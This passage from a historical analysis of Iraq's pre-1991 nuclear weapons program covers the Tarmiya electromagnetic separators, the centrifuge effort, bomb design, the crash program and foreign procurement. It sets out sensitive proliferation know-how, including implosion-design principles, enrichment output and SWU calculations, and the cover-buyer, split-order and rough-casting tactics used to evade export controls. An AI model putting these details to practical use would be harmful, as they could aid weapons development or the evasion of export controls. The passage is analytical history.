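Partly enriched feed would have raised output a great deal. A beam carries the same number of ions whatever their isotope, so feed with twice the share of uranium-235 delivers twice as much of it. According to a later IAEA account, this was why Iraq worked on chemical enrichment. Iraq was buying parts for a pilot plant that would have produced four tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 1 to 1.2 percent, a sensible size given that the beams at Tarmiya would have carried about 1.8 tonnes a year at full capacity. Feed at 1.2 percent would have raised Tarmiya's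 ceiling to about 23 kilograms of HEU, in the middle of Davis and Kay's range. According to the Wisconsin Project, Iraqi scientists had also sketched a combined chemical process to supply up to five tonnes a year at 4 to 8 percent. But in late 1990 that process was still a concept, and the work behind the pilot plant had not progressed beyond the laboratory.

### Tarmiya and its copy

The large separators stood in a hall of about 80 by 120 meters, which the inspectors called building 33. It had room for two parallel rows, each 60 meters long and holding 35 separators. Magnets and vacuum tanks alternated along each row, so that each magnet served the tanks on both sides of it. The eight separators Iraq had finished used nine magnets. Sharing magnets wasted less of the magnetic field and used less steel, and Oak Ridge had arranged its calutrons in ovals for the same reasons. One of the Iraqi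 magnets measured about 5.5 meters across with its coil and weighed more than 50 tons. Iraqi factories machined the poles from rough iron castings bought in Europe.

Two buildings beside the hall held about 130 one-megawatt transformers, nearly two for every separator, and an on-site substation could supply 175 megawatts. The 20 small separators were to go into a separate hall, building 245, with its own 25 transformers. Most of the other large buildings were for chemistry and had evaporators, tanks for separating dissolved uranium, and heavy air filters to stop particles from escaping. Davis and Kay put the cost of the whole complex at $2–3 billion.

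Tarmiya depended on other sites, including a plant at Al-Jazira, near Mosul, that made its feed. Iraq said the plant's uranium dioxide section had produced 96 tonnes by January 1991. The next section, which turned the dioxide into uranium tetrachloride, had two lines designed for 150 kilograms a day each, but only one had started up, in February 1990, and it ran unsteadily until November. Iraq declared a total of 1.2 tonnes of tetrachloride, enough to fill a separator 200 times. The IAEA inspectors judged that at full capacity the plant would have roughly met Tarmiya's needs.

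Two factories, Al-Radwan and Al-Ameer, used lathes six meters in diameter to cut the magnet poles. In the year before the war, parts for the separators made up 70 percent of their work. The managers of these and similar factories told inspectors they did not know what the parts were for. The atomic energy commission supplied the raw materials, special tools and drawings, and when it collected the finished parts, it also took back all the drawings and rejected parts. The managers' denials are convenient, but this procedure would certainly have kept most workers from learning much.

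Iraq built the second plant, at Ash Sharqat, from Tarmiya's plans. Al-Anbari claimed that Iraq had meant it as a substitute site, had abandoned it for enrichment once Tarmiya was finished, and had then planned to use it for plastic coating. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq decided on the copy late in 1987, either to replace Tarmiya if that plant was put out of action or to add to its output if needed. In Iraq's later declarations, separators were to go into Ash Sharqat after Tarmiya was full. The Iraq Survey Group's account is more plausible, because Al-Anbari was writing when Iraq still denied having a weapons program, and a plant with so much special equipment is unlikely to have been copied for plastic coating. No separators had arrived when the bombing began. At full capacity, the two plants together could have produced at most about 27 kilograms of HEU a year from natural uranium.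 That is close to the top of Davis and Kay's range, though their range is for Tarmiya alone.

### What was running in January 1991

Eight of the 70 large separators were working when the air war began. Iraq had started them up one at a time between 23 February and 10 September 1990. It was assembling another 17, with an improved lining, in the second row and installing their magnets, vacuum systems and power supplies. Inspectors confirmed both numbers after having a concrete slab removed at the site. The hall for the small separators was unfinished, and Iraq had never tested the one small separator it was assembling.

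The eight separators performed poorly. Iraq declared an average availability of 15 percent, and its operators said a separator yielded product only about 30 percent of the times they pumped it down. Davis and Kay describe one machine that did somewhat better. Its ion sources approached 100 milliamperes, and it was available 15 to 25 percent of the time. The chemical buildings were not working, so Iraq had to send the graphite pockets to Tuwaitha to recover the uranium.

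The sources give different sizes for the machines, apparently because they describe different machines. Davis and Kay give beam radii of 500 millimeters, later enlarged to 1,000, which matches the prototypes at Tuwaitha. The IAEA inspectors and the Wisconsin Project list a still smaller test machine there, with a radius of 400 millimeters, and give 1,200 millimeters for Tarmiya. The Iraq Survey Group calls the Tarmiya machines R120, after the same radius in centimeters. The poles measured 4.5 meters across, but this is the width of the iron and does not indicate the beam radius.

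The sources also disagree about how much enriched uranium Iraq produced. Davis and Kay report that Iraq declared some 600 grams from Tarmiya, enriched to an average of 4 percent. The Wisconsin Project gives 685 grams at 3 percent, plus 640 grams at 7.2 percent from the prototypes at Tuwaitha. The two Tarmiya figures amount to similar quantities of uranium-235, 24 and 21 grams. Adding Tuwaitha brings the total to less than 70 grams, under half a percent of what a bomb needs.

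The highest enrichment levels Iraq reached are less certain. The IAEA inspectors recorded an Iraqi claim of 17 percent for gram quantities and 45 percent for milligrams. Davis and Kay say Iraq had obtained less than a gram of uranium enriched above 10 percent, although they may mean only Tarmiya. The Iraq Survey Group says the plant produced "micrograms of enriched uranium", which cannot be the total across all enrichment levels if the other figures are even roughly correct.

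All these numbers come from Iraqi declarations, which inspectors had reason to check. The inspectors first calculated, using very optimistic assumptions, that Tuwaitha could have produced up to 3 kilograms of enriched material. After learning more about the experiments there, they thought a much lower figure was likely.

For Tarmiya, the declared amount is low even for machines in this condition. Eight separators with four beams of 100 milliamperes each, running 15 percent of the time, would carry about 270 grams of uranium-235 in a full year. Iraq had started them up in stages, so they had run for seven or eight months on average, enough for roughly 160 grams. The declared product contained about a seventh of that. Iraq could have hidden some material, but the gap does not prove it, because the currents were presumably lower for most of the year and much of the uranium-235 must have missed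 the pockets.

The low enrichment is another sign of trouble. At the design figure of 12 percent, about one in 20 of the uranium-238 atoms in the beam would have ended up in the uranium-235 pocket, but at the 3 percent achieved, nearly one in four did.

### Would the full plant have worked?

Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have brought all 70 separators up to their design performance, but they were impressed. They found the equipment built to the highest standards, and the engineers and physicists they interviewed at length had raised and solved the relevant questions on the prototypes. Gsponer and Hurni think the only real obstacle was making a good ion source, and Iraq had increased the current from its sources from half a milliampere to nearly 100. Oak Ridge had also shown, with much cruder machines, that a plant of this type could make enough uranium for a bomb.

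Iraq still had to raise the current by half, more than triple the availability and cut the stray uranium-238 by about three quarters, all at once, and a stronger beam tends to increase the stray uranium-238. The samples at 17 and 45 percent suggest that Iraqi separators could separate well, but only in tiny amounts. Iraq had also not yet tried the small separators, which were to do the harder separation. If the large separators had kept producing uranium enriched to 3 or 4 percent instead of 12, one pass through the small ones would probably not have been enough.

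Iraq would probably have had a working plant eventually, but the timing depends on how fast it could install separators and how well they ran. It had been adding roughly one a month in 1990, and with 17 in assembly it may have been about to go faster. The table shows when the plant, starting with the eight separators of January 1991, would have made 20 kilograms of HEU from natural uranium, enough for one implosion weapon.

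| Large separators added each month | Output of each separator | First 20 kg of HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Iraq's design, with no losses | August 1993 |
| One | Iraq's design, with no losses | July 1994 |
| Two | Oak Ridge's rate in 1945 | August 1995 |
| One | Oak Ridge's rate in 1945 | October 1996 |

Even the later dates could be too early, since they assume that every separator, including the first eight, performs at the stated level from the start and that the small separators are ready to finish the product. Based on the product Iraq declared from Tarmiya, the first eight separators alone would have needed about 500 years.

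According to the heading of Davis and Kay's article, Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Thirty months is roughly how long Iraq would have needed if it had added two separators a month and every one had worked as designed. Eighteen months would have required all 70 separators to be running at full design performance almost immediately. The JIC's revised date of 1993 for a first weapon is similarly optimistic about Iraq's engineering if EMIS alone was to supply the material. With ordinary start-up problems, 1995 or 1996 seems more realistic, unless Iraq had found a source of partly enriched feed.

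## Centrifuges, bomb design and the crash program

While Jaffar's group was installing separators at Tarmiya, a rival team at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, was trying to build gas centrifuges. Its leader, Mahdi Ubeidy, had worked on gaseous diffusion at Tuwaitha until the team broke away in August 1987. Inspectors mostly attributed the split to bad relations with Jaffar and to the team's belief that EMIS was moving too slowly. But Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the program, told Albright that Ubeidy had boasted to Hussein Kamel that he could separate uranium isotopes in the laboratory, had failed when Kamel held him to it, and had then blamed Jaffar.

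### Centrifuges

When Iraq reviewed enrichment methods in 1981, it judged centrifuges too difficult. The main part of a centrifuge is the rotor, a thin-walled cylinder that spins in a vacuum with uranium hexafluoride gas inside. A faster rotor separates the uranium isotopes better, but its wall has to be light and very strong, and a small imbalance can wreck the machine. Engineers pipe many centrifuges together in a cascade, where each stage passes slightly more enriched gas to the next.

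Ubeidy's team began with the oil centrifuge, an American design from the 1930s and 1940s, because much of the mechanical information was public. It finished its first machine by the end of 1987 but could not get it up to speed. The engineers did not discover that they had machined the rotating parts badly until they imported a sophisticated German balancing machine. The rotor eventually passed 50,000 revolutions per minute, but it reached no more than about 25,000 with gas inside, which was too slow to separate uranium noticeably. The team gave up on the design in 1989.

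In August 1988 two German centrifuge specialists, Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, came to Baghdad with staff of H+H Metalform, a German company that was already helping Iraq make missiles. They brought two secret drawings of centrifuges developed in Germany around 1970. Stemmler later supplied about 70 classified reports, many of them on early machines of Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. He was presumably the Stemmler who later dismissed talk of an Iraqi bomb within a year as "ridiculous". He probably knew more about the Iraqi centrifuge team's progress than almost any other outsider, but he also had an obvious reason to play down what he had helped it do.

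A third German, Karl Heinz Schaab, joined in the spring of 1989. He provided about 40 carbon-fiber rotors and another 90 or so secret reports, and the Iraqis said he personally helped them assemble their first prototype. In August 1989 he also gave them an incomplete set of drawings for a three-meter Urenco centrifuge from the mid-1980s, which had roughly ten times the capacity of the machine they were building. The team raised the roof of a hall at Rashdiya to fit the three-meter machines, so it clearly meant to build them one day, although Iraq later described its work on the larger design as a "spare time" study.

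In 1990 the team had two test stands, each with one centrifuge. The first, which started in the spring, spun a rotor at up to 60,000 revolutions per minute, or about 450 meters per second at the wall. The second began running with uranium hexafluoride in July. It produced no stock of enriched uranium, because the operators mixed the slightly enriched gas back into the rest and reused it.

Engineers measure a centrifuge's capacity in separative work units (SWU) a year. In a test run at the end of 1990, the Iraqi machine reached 1.9 SWU a year. Making one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 160 SWU if the plant leaves 0.5 percent uranium-235 in its waste, as Albright assumes. One such machine would have taken more than 80 years to make a kilogram, and Iraq would have needed about 1,700 of them to make 20 kilograms in a year.

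Iraq planned to mass-produce centrifuges at Al Furat, about 30 kilometers south of Baghdad. Construction was nearly complete when the war began. By August 1990 Iraq was close to acquiring all the machine tools it needed, but the embargo blocked the rest. Iraq told inspectors in 1991 that the factory could have produced 200 centrifuges a year, while the inspectors thought 600 more likely and 2,000 possible. In 1996 Iraq changed its account and said it had planned to make 1,000 a year from 1992 and 4,000 after an expansion. The later figures include many centrifuges that would have failed. Albright assumes that Iraq would have had to reject between half and three quarters of the centrifuges it made.

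The official goal was a plant of 1,000 centrifuges in 1994, making 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. The output is realistic for machines as good as the one on the test stand, but the date looks much too early. Iraq could not yet make its own rotors, and according to FAS, it could produce uranium hexafluoride only on a laboratory scale. Ubeidy told Albright that he had not expected to have 1,000 machines before 1997 or 1998. Albright is skeptical, because Ubeidy's team produced no documents to support this and had been receiving foreign equipment and advice remarkably fast. But the team owed so much of its progress to foreign help that any interruption would have delayed it greatly.

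### Diffusion, chemical and laser enrichment

Iraq's other enrichment methods never got beyond the laboratory. For gaseous diffusion, Iraq originally planned a cascade of several hundred stages that would produce four to five tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year as feed for the separators. Each stage needed a porous barrier that could withstand a very corrosive gas, and a compressor to push the gas through. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) records that the Iraqis got one type of aluminum barrier to separate isotopes but failed to copy foreign compressors. Albright adds that this kind of barrier is usually too fragile for an industrial plant. Iraq stopped work on diffusion in 1989 and concentrated on centrifuges.

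Iraqi chemists did not begin developing chemical enrichment, the replacement source of feed, until the spring of 1988. They were essentially copying one French and one Japanese process, and had not started building a pilot plant when the war began. The embargo had canceled their order for glass columns and other equipment from France.

The laser group had been working since 1981 and achieved the least. Export controls and wary suppliers kept it from getting the instruments it needed. In 1987, Iraq moved several of the group's best people to other projects, notably EMIS. Inspectors found no sign that the lasers had separated any uranium.

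### Designing the bomb

In an implosion bomb, a shell of high explosive must squeeze the fissile metal core evenly from all sides, but a detonation spreads outward from the point where it starts. Designers therefore use explosive lenses, blocks that combine faster and slower explosives so that the separate waves merge into a single sphere closing in on the core. A firing set triggers all the detonators at almost exactly the same moment, and an initiator releases neutrons to start the chain reaction while the core is compressed. Because small errors in shape or timing can ruin the result, designers need both calculations and many test explosions with a harmless metal in place of the core.

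In April 1987 Kamel set up a small team to study what a weapons program would require. The team later became PC-3's weaponization group and moved much of its work from Tuwaitha to Al Atheer. The Al Qa Qaa explosives works began helping with the explosive package in 1987.

By January 1991 the group had produced several versions of the design, the last in a July 1990 report. It had tested explosives for the lenses, and on 12 January, days before the bombing, it fixed their size. The IAEA took this as a strong sign that the group had also settled what would go inside them. Iraq denied this and said the group had chosen the size mainly to fit a missile. The IAEA's inference is reasonable, since a designer would normally want to know the size of the core before ordering the lenses. But the group was under great pressure and may not have worked in that order.

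Davis and Kay report that the Iraqis did sophisticated work in metallurgy, chemistry and detonation engineering and had the high-speed cameras needed to study explosions. The group was weaker in electronics and apparently had trouble developing adequate capacitors and detonators for the firing set. According to Albright, it also had not finished designing the lenses or the initiator. In a report the United Nations circulated in December 1991, inspectors called Iraq's answers to their questions about weaponization "vague and general". The previous inspection team had concluded that, if Iraq's account was true, the country did not yet have a practical implosion system.

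Even a working bomb would have been hard to deliver. Iraq wanted to put it on a missile, but the design closest to completion was about 120 centimeters across, and the Al Hussein missile only had room for a device of 70 to 80 centimeters. A larger missile would not have been ready until 1993. American analysts had judged that a device made quickly from existing HEU would be too big for a missile, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

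### The crash program

In mid-August 1990 Kamel ordered his scientists to take the safeguarded reactor fuel and finish a bomb within six months. The 175 fuel elements they planned to use had originally contained 39.5 kilograms of HEU, with an average enrichment of 84 percent. This was nearly twice the amount Milhollin described to the Senate that November. Most of the difference was Soviet fuel that was dangerously radioactive after a long time in the reactor.

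To recover the uranium, workers would have dissolved the fuel elements and purified the solution behind thick shielding. They stripped out a French-built laboratory for handling radioactive material at Tuwaitha and installed the new equipment there. The equipment was ready to run on the eve of the bombing, and workers had already cut the ends off one unused French element. At the planned rate of one element a day, they would have finished the stock in early July 1991.

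A second group would have turned the purified uranium into metal. It had completed most of its construction and trial runs, but it planned to make the metal in pieces of only 250 grams, partly to avoid an accidental chain reaction. Melting many small pieces together wastes more uranium than melting a few large ones. Albright thinks these losses alone could have kept Iraq from making a second bomb from the fuel, and he finds it credible that Iraq planned only one device, as it claimed.

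The Soviet fuel also needed further enrichment. It had started at 80 percent uranium-235 and now averaged 70, because half of it had spent time in the reactor. Ubeidy's team was to raise it to 93 percent with a small cascade at Rashdiya. Most of the enrichment work had already been done, so treating all of the fuel would have taken only about 26 separative work units (SWU), around 1 percent of the effort needed to make the same product from natural uranium. For that amount of work, 49 centrifuges would have been enough.

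But the team could not build even 49 centrifuges, because only about 20 of its 50 carbon-fiber rotors were usable and the machine it had bought to make more never arrived. Its December 1990 schedule called for feeding uranium into the cascade in July 1991 and finishing the enrichment three to six months later. Hamza said the scientists had therefore begun calculating whether a bomb would work with the fuel as it was, which would have removed the slowest step in preparing the material but required more of it.

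The crash program also delayed the long-term one. After September 1990 Iraq moved many engineers and technicians from Tarmiya to Tuwaitha to work on the reactor fuel, which slowed the installation of separators.

### How close was Iraq?

Iraq needed both fissile material and a working device, so the date of its first bomb depended on whichever took longer. Many published estimates cover only one. Some assume Iraq would have used reactor fuel, while others assume it would have enriched the uranium itself. Where an estimate gives only a length of time, the table counts from January 1991.

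| Estimate | Source | What it measures | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Hussein Kamel, as reported in 1995 | A finished bomb, probably from reactor fuel | April 1991 |
| Mid to late 1991 | Several inspectors, cited by Albright | One device from reactor fuel, if Iraq solved its remaining problems | Mid to late 1991 |
| 6 to 24 months | Experts cited by FAS | One device from reactor fuel in an all-out effort | July 1991 to January 1993 |
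| End of 1992 at the earliest | Iraqi scientists, cited by FAS | Assembly of the device from reactor fuel | End of 1992 or later |
| 18 to 30 months | Davis and Kay | Enough Iraqi-made HEU for a bomb | July 1992 to July 1993 |
| Late 1992 at the earliest | IAEA | First device containing Iraqi-made HEU | Late 1992 or later |
| At least 3 years | Weapon designers from four nuclear powers, cited by FAS | A working bomb, if Iraq kept to its broad program | 1994 or later |
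| 1995 | Albright | Enough Iraqi-made HEU for a bomb | 1995 |

Kamel's figure is not credible. The quickest way to get one bomb's worth of uranium-235 was to dissolve the French fuel and then the unused Soviet fuel. At one element a day, this would have taken about 12 weeks, even with no losses. Inspectors thought Iraq could have dissolved the fuel faster, but it would still have had to make the metal, finish designing the bomb's lenses and initiator, and complete the bomb.

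The British reached the same conclusion in August 1995. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes an assessment in which the JIC linked Kamel's claim to the crash program and judged the claim very unlikely to be right. But the JIC also said that Iraq had too little fissile material for a device, which is harder to accept. The unused and lightly used fuel alone contained about 22 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than one implosion weapon needs, although Iraq had not yet extracted any of it. Iraq claimed that it had dropped the plan because inspectors would have noticed. This is hard to believe, since the extraction equipment was ready to start when the bombs fell.

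Estimates that the same device could have been ready in 1991 or in late 1992 differ mainly over how quickly Iraq could have solved its design problems. The material could have been ready by the second half of 1991 if the scientists had skipped the extra enrichment. The four-power group of weapon designers, which studied captured Iraqi documents in April 1992, found bottlenecks that could have taken at least three years to resolve. The group was assessing a program that pursued several approaches at once, and a team willing to accept a crude, untested bomb might have moved faster. Still, Iraq had spent three years on the design without producing a practical implosion system, so 1992 seems more likely than 1991. The Iraqi scientists' date deserves some weight because they knew the work best, though they also had a motive to make it look less advanced.

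For a bomb made from Iraq's own uranium, the weapons-grade material would probably have been the last part ready. Davis and Kay's range assumes that the separators would have performed about as designed. Albright later studied the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized. He found that the eight separators at Tarmiya had run at about 5 percent of their design output in November 1990, which was their best month according to Iraq's 1991 declaration. He concluded that the plant could not have made its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium before mid-1993, and probably would have taken at least a year or two longer.

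Albright projected that EMIS and centrifuges together would have produced about 14 kilograms by the end of 1994 and 34 by the end of 1995. The centrifuge part is optimistic, since it assumes a cascade of 120 machines by early 1993, although only one machine had ever run with uranium. But the first bomb does not depend on the centrifuges, because in his projection EMIS alone would have made about 20 kilograms by the end of 1995.

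Iraq might have sped up Tarmiya by feeding it uranium that was already slightly enriched. A planning document of September 1987 assumed that the plant would start with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5 percent, which would have brought the first 15 kilograms forward to August 1991. Iraq owned 1.77 tonnes enriched to 2.6 percent, bought from Italy and under safeguards. The document's author said that he had been given the figures and did not know where the uranium would come from, but they match the Italian uranium very closely. With such feed, a plant that gained two well-functioning separators a month could have made 20 kilograms of HEU in about 15 months from January 1991. The early end of Davis and Kay's range was therefore possible in theory, but the separators were not working well, and Jaffar said Tarmiya might not have been ready to use the Italian uranium until January 1992 or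 even January 1993.

Iraq would therefore most likely have built a bomb from its own uranium around 1995, and the crash program might have produced a single crude device two or three years earlier. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) similarly projected a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. The mid-1990s date is close to the JIC's prewar schedule, although the British had based that schedule on the wrong kind of plant.

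The bomb design remains the least certain part of this reconstruction. The Washington Institute says the most significant gap in the inspectors' knowledge was how close Iraq had come to building a weapon, because they lacked documents on it. The inspectors repeatedly asked Iraq to add a summary of what it had achieved by January 1991 to its official declaration. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate (1997), in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, refused because such an assessment would be "both speculative and subjective". It also worried that the summary would start new disputes when Iraq wanted the inspectors to close the file so that the UN would lift sanctions.

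### Staff and cost

Davis and Kay's figures of 7,000 scientists, 20,000 workers and $5–10 billion are early ones, from Kay's Senate testimony in October 1991, only weeks after his team had seized the program's personnel and purchasing records. Later estimates roughly support the figure for scientists. In 1993 the CIA told Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, and the Iraq Survey Group's "several thousand" is compatible with that. Albright thinks only a few hundred of them were key people. The figure of 20,000 workers is harder to check.

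The $5 billion cost estimate looks too high. Albright says the five enrichment methods cost more than $1 billion, and Dillon and Baute give more than $3 billion for the whole program. Neither figure rules out $5 billion, but the known contracts for Tarmiya suggest a lower total. Davis and Kay put the cost of that complex at $2–3 billion. According to an Iraqi document, the Yugoslav firm was to put up the Tarmiya buildings for about $110 million, and Iraq set aside another $55 million for the chemical buildings and the electrical substation. The separators were an additional cost, but they would have had to cost more than ten times as much as the buildings for the complex to reach even $2 billion. Iraq made most of the separator parts in state factories, where the work would have been cheaper than in the West and is hard to price in dollars.

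## Purchases abroad: what they showed and hid

Both of Iraq's main enrichment programs depended on foreign suppliers, so as they grew they left records of orders, payments and shipments in other countries. Such records reveal more when the goods have few other uses. A vacuum pump could be for a food plant, a university or a bomb program, but a rotor for a uranium centrifuge has essentially one use.

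A foreign order is stronger evidence of a secret enrichment plant when few countries without one would place it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst puts the odds that a country has such a plant at 1 to 20. If every country with a plant buys vacuum pumps, but so do nine in ten countries without one, a pump order raises the odds only to about 1 to 18. If every country with a plant would order centrifuge rotors abroad, but only one in a hundred of the others would, a rotor order raises the odds to 5 to 1.

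Ubeidy's centrifuge team had to buy many items that, like rotors, hinted at their purpose, while Jaffar's EMIS group could mostly manage with less revealing items, such as pumps. This largely explains why foreign governments knew about the centrifuges and why the JIC's 1990 estimate considered only centrifuges.

### Shopping for centrifuges

The rotor of a modern centrifuge needs either carbon fiber or maraging steel, an alloy that stays very strong when it is thin. A flow-forming machine makes a steel rotor by pressing a tube against a spinning core, called a mandrel, until the wall is thin and even. Davis and Kay point out that export controls covered the steel, the flow-forming machines and the carbon-fiber rotors, yet Iraq had plenty of all three.

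Some of the equipment also came with attachments that left little doubt about its purpose. In its report on the eighth inspection, the IAEA (1991) lists a flow-forming machine with a purpose-made mandrel and rollers, and an electron-beam welder with a fixture for holding rotor tubes. The inspectors thought some manufacturers might not have known that Iraq was the customer, but were sure that the intermediaries had known and could at least have inferred what the equipment was for.

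Iraq bought most of this before it had a working prototype. In late 1988, the centrifuge officials debated at length whether to buy early, according to *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s* on exportcontrols.info, a website by Albright's research institute, ISIS. Buying early could waste money if the design changed, but waiting would give Western intelligence agencies more time to discover the program and obstruct it. The officials decided to buy early. The same site's *List of Key Contracts or Orders* dates six letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay a supplier, to between 19 and 30 January 1989. They covered aluminum tubes, aluminum forgings, maraging steel, a flow-forming machine, a machine for trimming cylinders and the electron-beam welder. Anyone who had seen all six letters together would probably have recognized a centrifuge factory, but each letter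 went to a different company.

Iraq's missile program could explain some of these orders. H+H Metalform had only seven employees in 1987, when Iraq offered it a contract worth 27.4 million marks for flow-forming machines to make missile tubes. According to *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001), banks refused to finance the work, so the Iraqi buyer lent the company the money and took a half share in the company for ten years. In December 1988, H+H also agreed to sell the centrifuge team a flow-forming machine for 6.3 million marks, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. An official who noticed these machines going to Iraq could reasonably have assumed they were all for missiles.

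A military purpose did not necessarily stop a sale, either. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* describes American exports of precision machine tools and lasers that were approved in early 1988 with the declared purpose of "general military repair applications such as jet engines, rocketcases, etc."

The centrifuge team also wanted ready-made parts for 50 prototypes. It gave drawings of individual components to four companies in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. In some cases it had ordered machine tools from the same company and asked for the components as samples of what the tools could do, so the request could pass as quality control.

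Suppliers sometimes grew suspicious without any benefit to their governments. In 1989, 22 members of the team took a course at Interatom, a German firm that built centrifuge cascades for Urenco. They asked for vacuum training at pressures they knew Interatom did not work with, pretended to be disappointed, and settled for the training they had wanted all along. One Interatom official noticed that the visitors were asking sensitive questions, but he complained to one of the Iraqi leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful.

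In 1987 Hamza led a delegation to Germany to buy a foundry for Iraq's weaponization program. The foundry was for shaping uranium, but the delegation claimed it was for tungsten. Hamza recalled that the two companies bidding for the contract saw through this and helped the Iraqis find cover stories for some of the equipment. Iraq declined their bid. If Hamza is right, the companies knew more about Iraq's plans for a bomb in 1987 than most intelligence analysts did in 1990.

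### How many centrifuges?

The scale of the centrifuge purchases became clear only in January 1992, after the German government sent the inspectors information about its companies' sales. Iraq had not declared these materials. Confronted with the figures, Iraqi officials confirmed them and also disclosed buying maraging steel. The table gives the quantities from the IAEA's *Informe de la novena inspección sobre el terreno del OIEA* (1992), its report on the ninth inspection, and from Davis and Kay.

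| Material | Amount | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum tubes for vacuum housings | 300 tonnes | 2,500 centrifuges |
| Maraging steel for rotors, end caps and baffles | 100 tonnes | About 5,000 centrifuges |
| Aluminum tubes for molecular pumps | 84 tonnes | 6,000 pumps |
| Ferrite spacers and soft-iron ring cores | 240,000 spacers and 10,000 cores | 10,000 motors |

Iraq's materials were enough for different numbers of centrifuges, so the scarcest one set the limit. Iraq could have built at most 2,500 complete centrifuges without buying more tubes for the housings. Its experts expected to scrap half of some components, which might have left enough for about 1,250 machines, not far above the official goal of 1,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kay's claim, quoted by the Middle East Policy Council, that Iraq had acquired the material and designs for 20,000 centrifuges.

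The purchases also made the centrifuge program look more advanced than it was. Iraq had materials for thousands of centrifuges but had run only one with uranium. The inspectors concluded that it was buying materials whenever it had the chance, although it had not settled the design and could not yet mass-produce the machines.

Iraq claimed that it had melted nearly all of the metal before the inspections began. In February 1992 the IAEA (1992) weighed a sample of the steel ingots and estimated the total at 95.6 tonnes, give or take 10 percent, which seemed to match Iraq's declaration of just under 97 tonnes of melted steel. But after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over another 17 tonnes of maraging steel, along with enough carbon fiber for more than 1,000 centrifuges, according to ISIS's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Iraq had apparently bought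 more steel than it had admitted. As with prewar safeguards, checking the declared stock had not shown inspectors whether there was another.

### The magnet iron

According to the German government, the ferrite parts went to the State Establishment for Electrical Industries in Baghdad (called the State Electric Establishment in some reports) between January and May 1990. The same organization also ordered iron for the EMIS magnets. Ubeidy's team and Jaffar's group were rivals, but they seem to have used the same cover buyer.

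Tarmiya needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron, which magnetizes easily, for its magnet poles and for the return irons that complete the magnetic circuit. A foreign contractor built Iraq a suitable foundry in 1988, but the contract did not include the know-how for this kind of iron, and the foundry could not make it until June 1990. exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* reports that Iraq bought more than 5,600 tonnes from six European companies, including 3,600 tonnes for Tarmiya.

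The IAEA reconstructed how one of these purchases worked. The State Establishment ordered six big iron pieces from a large foundry in western Europe, which shipped them directly to Iraq. At about the same time, a European company ordered 28 pieces from the same foundry. Six were identical to those in the first order, twelve were halves of the same shape, and ten were parts of return irons. The foundry sent these 28 pieces to a German seaport, and from there they went on to Iraq.

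The two orders came to 18 magnet cores, counting two halves as one core. Tarmiya's two rows of large separators would have needed 72 magnets in total, since each row needed one more magnet than it had separators. If each magnet took one core, this foundry supplied a quarter of the cores. Its managers said the European company would have ordered more if the foundry could have met the delivery schedule.

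The foundry cast and roughly machined the pieces, and the Al Radwan factory in Iraq cut them to their final shape. Davis and Kay believe Iraq chose the rough specifications to avoid raising suspicion. The method worked, because the iron the foundry shipped "provided no clue" to its use, in the inspectors' words. The cover buyer concealed which Iraqi organization wanted the iron, and the intermediary concealed how much of it was going to Iraq. But the rough casting probably mattered most, because even a foundry that knew who its customer was could not have worked out what the iron was for.

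### Power supplies, copper and a building contractor

Iraq could not disguise its power supplies so easily, because EMIS needs a very steady high voltage, and an engineer could see this requirement in the order. If the voltage rose by just 1.3 percent, uranium-235 would follow the path that uranium-238 took before, and the separation would fail, so the power supply has to keep the voltage far steadier than that.

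Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 power supplies, and very few companies made them. The Iraqis feared that a large order would alert the suppliers' governments, so they bought about 40 from seven companies in Germany, Denmark, Italy and the United States, and copied several of the models. In December 1988 an Iraqi state purchasing office agreed to buy six from Universal Voltronics, an American company, for about $1 million, and certified that they were for radio-frequency heating and for testing components. The company accepted this, although five of the six had the voltage stability that EMIS requires. Iraq still had to import most of the parts for its copies, but the parts were cheap and easy to find.

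The copper for the magnet coils worried the Iraqis too. They needed hollow conductors, which let cooling water flow through the coil, and could not make them at home. Between 1983 and 1990 they received about 800 tonnes from one Finnish company, Outokumpu, which never seemed suspicious of the orders. Iraq could have made its own vacuum pumps, but found it could buy enough in Germany, Switzerland and Japan without attracting attention. For the collectors, it bought graphite one grade below nuclear quality because that required no export permit.

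Of everything the EMIS group wanted to buy abroad, only low-enriched uranium not under safeguards would have pointed clearly to a secret enrichment program, though not to the method. Iraq later said that it had asked Brazil for about five tonnes around the end of 1989, and that Brazil had refused.

Iraq also had to hide the purpose of Tarmiya from the company that designed and built it, the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav state firm that specialized in military factories. Iraq told the company that the site would make heavy military equipment, which explained both the large halls and the enormous demand for electricity. The engineers drew up their designs inside the offices of an Iraqi state enterprise and could not take them away. If an engineer asked about a building, the Iraqis said it was a "technological hall". As soon as the company finished a group of buildings,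 the Iraqis took them over and kept its staff out, so the builders never saw a separator.

The builders noticed that the Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult somebody else about technical decisions. They concluded that an unknown company, probably from western Europe, was supplying the plant's technology. They were right that someone else was involved, but it was the hidden customer, Iraq's nuclear program. The program later sent one of its own engineers to pose as the new supervisor, mainly to save time.

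### Seizures and arrests before the war

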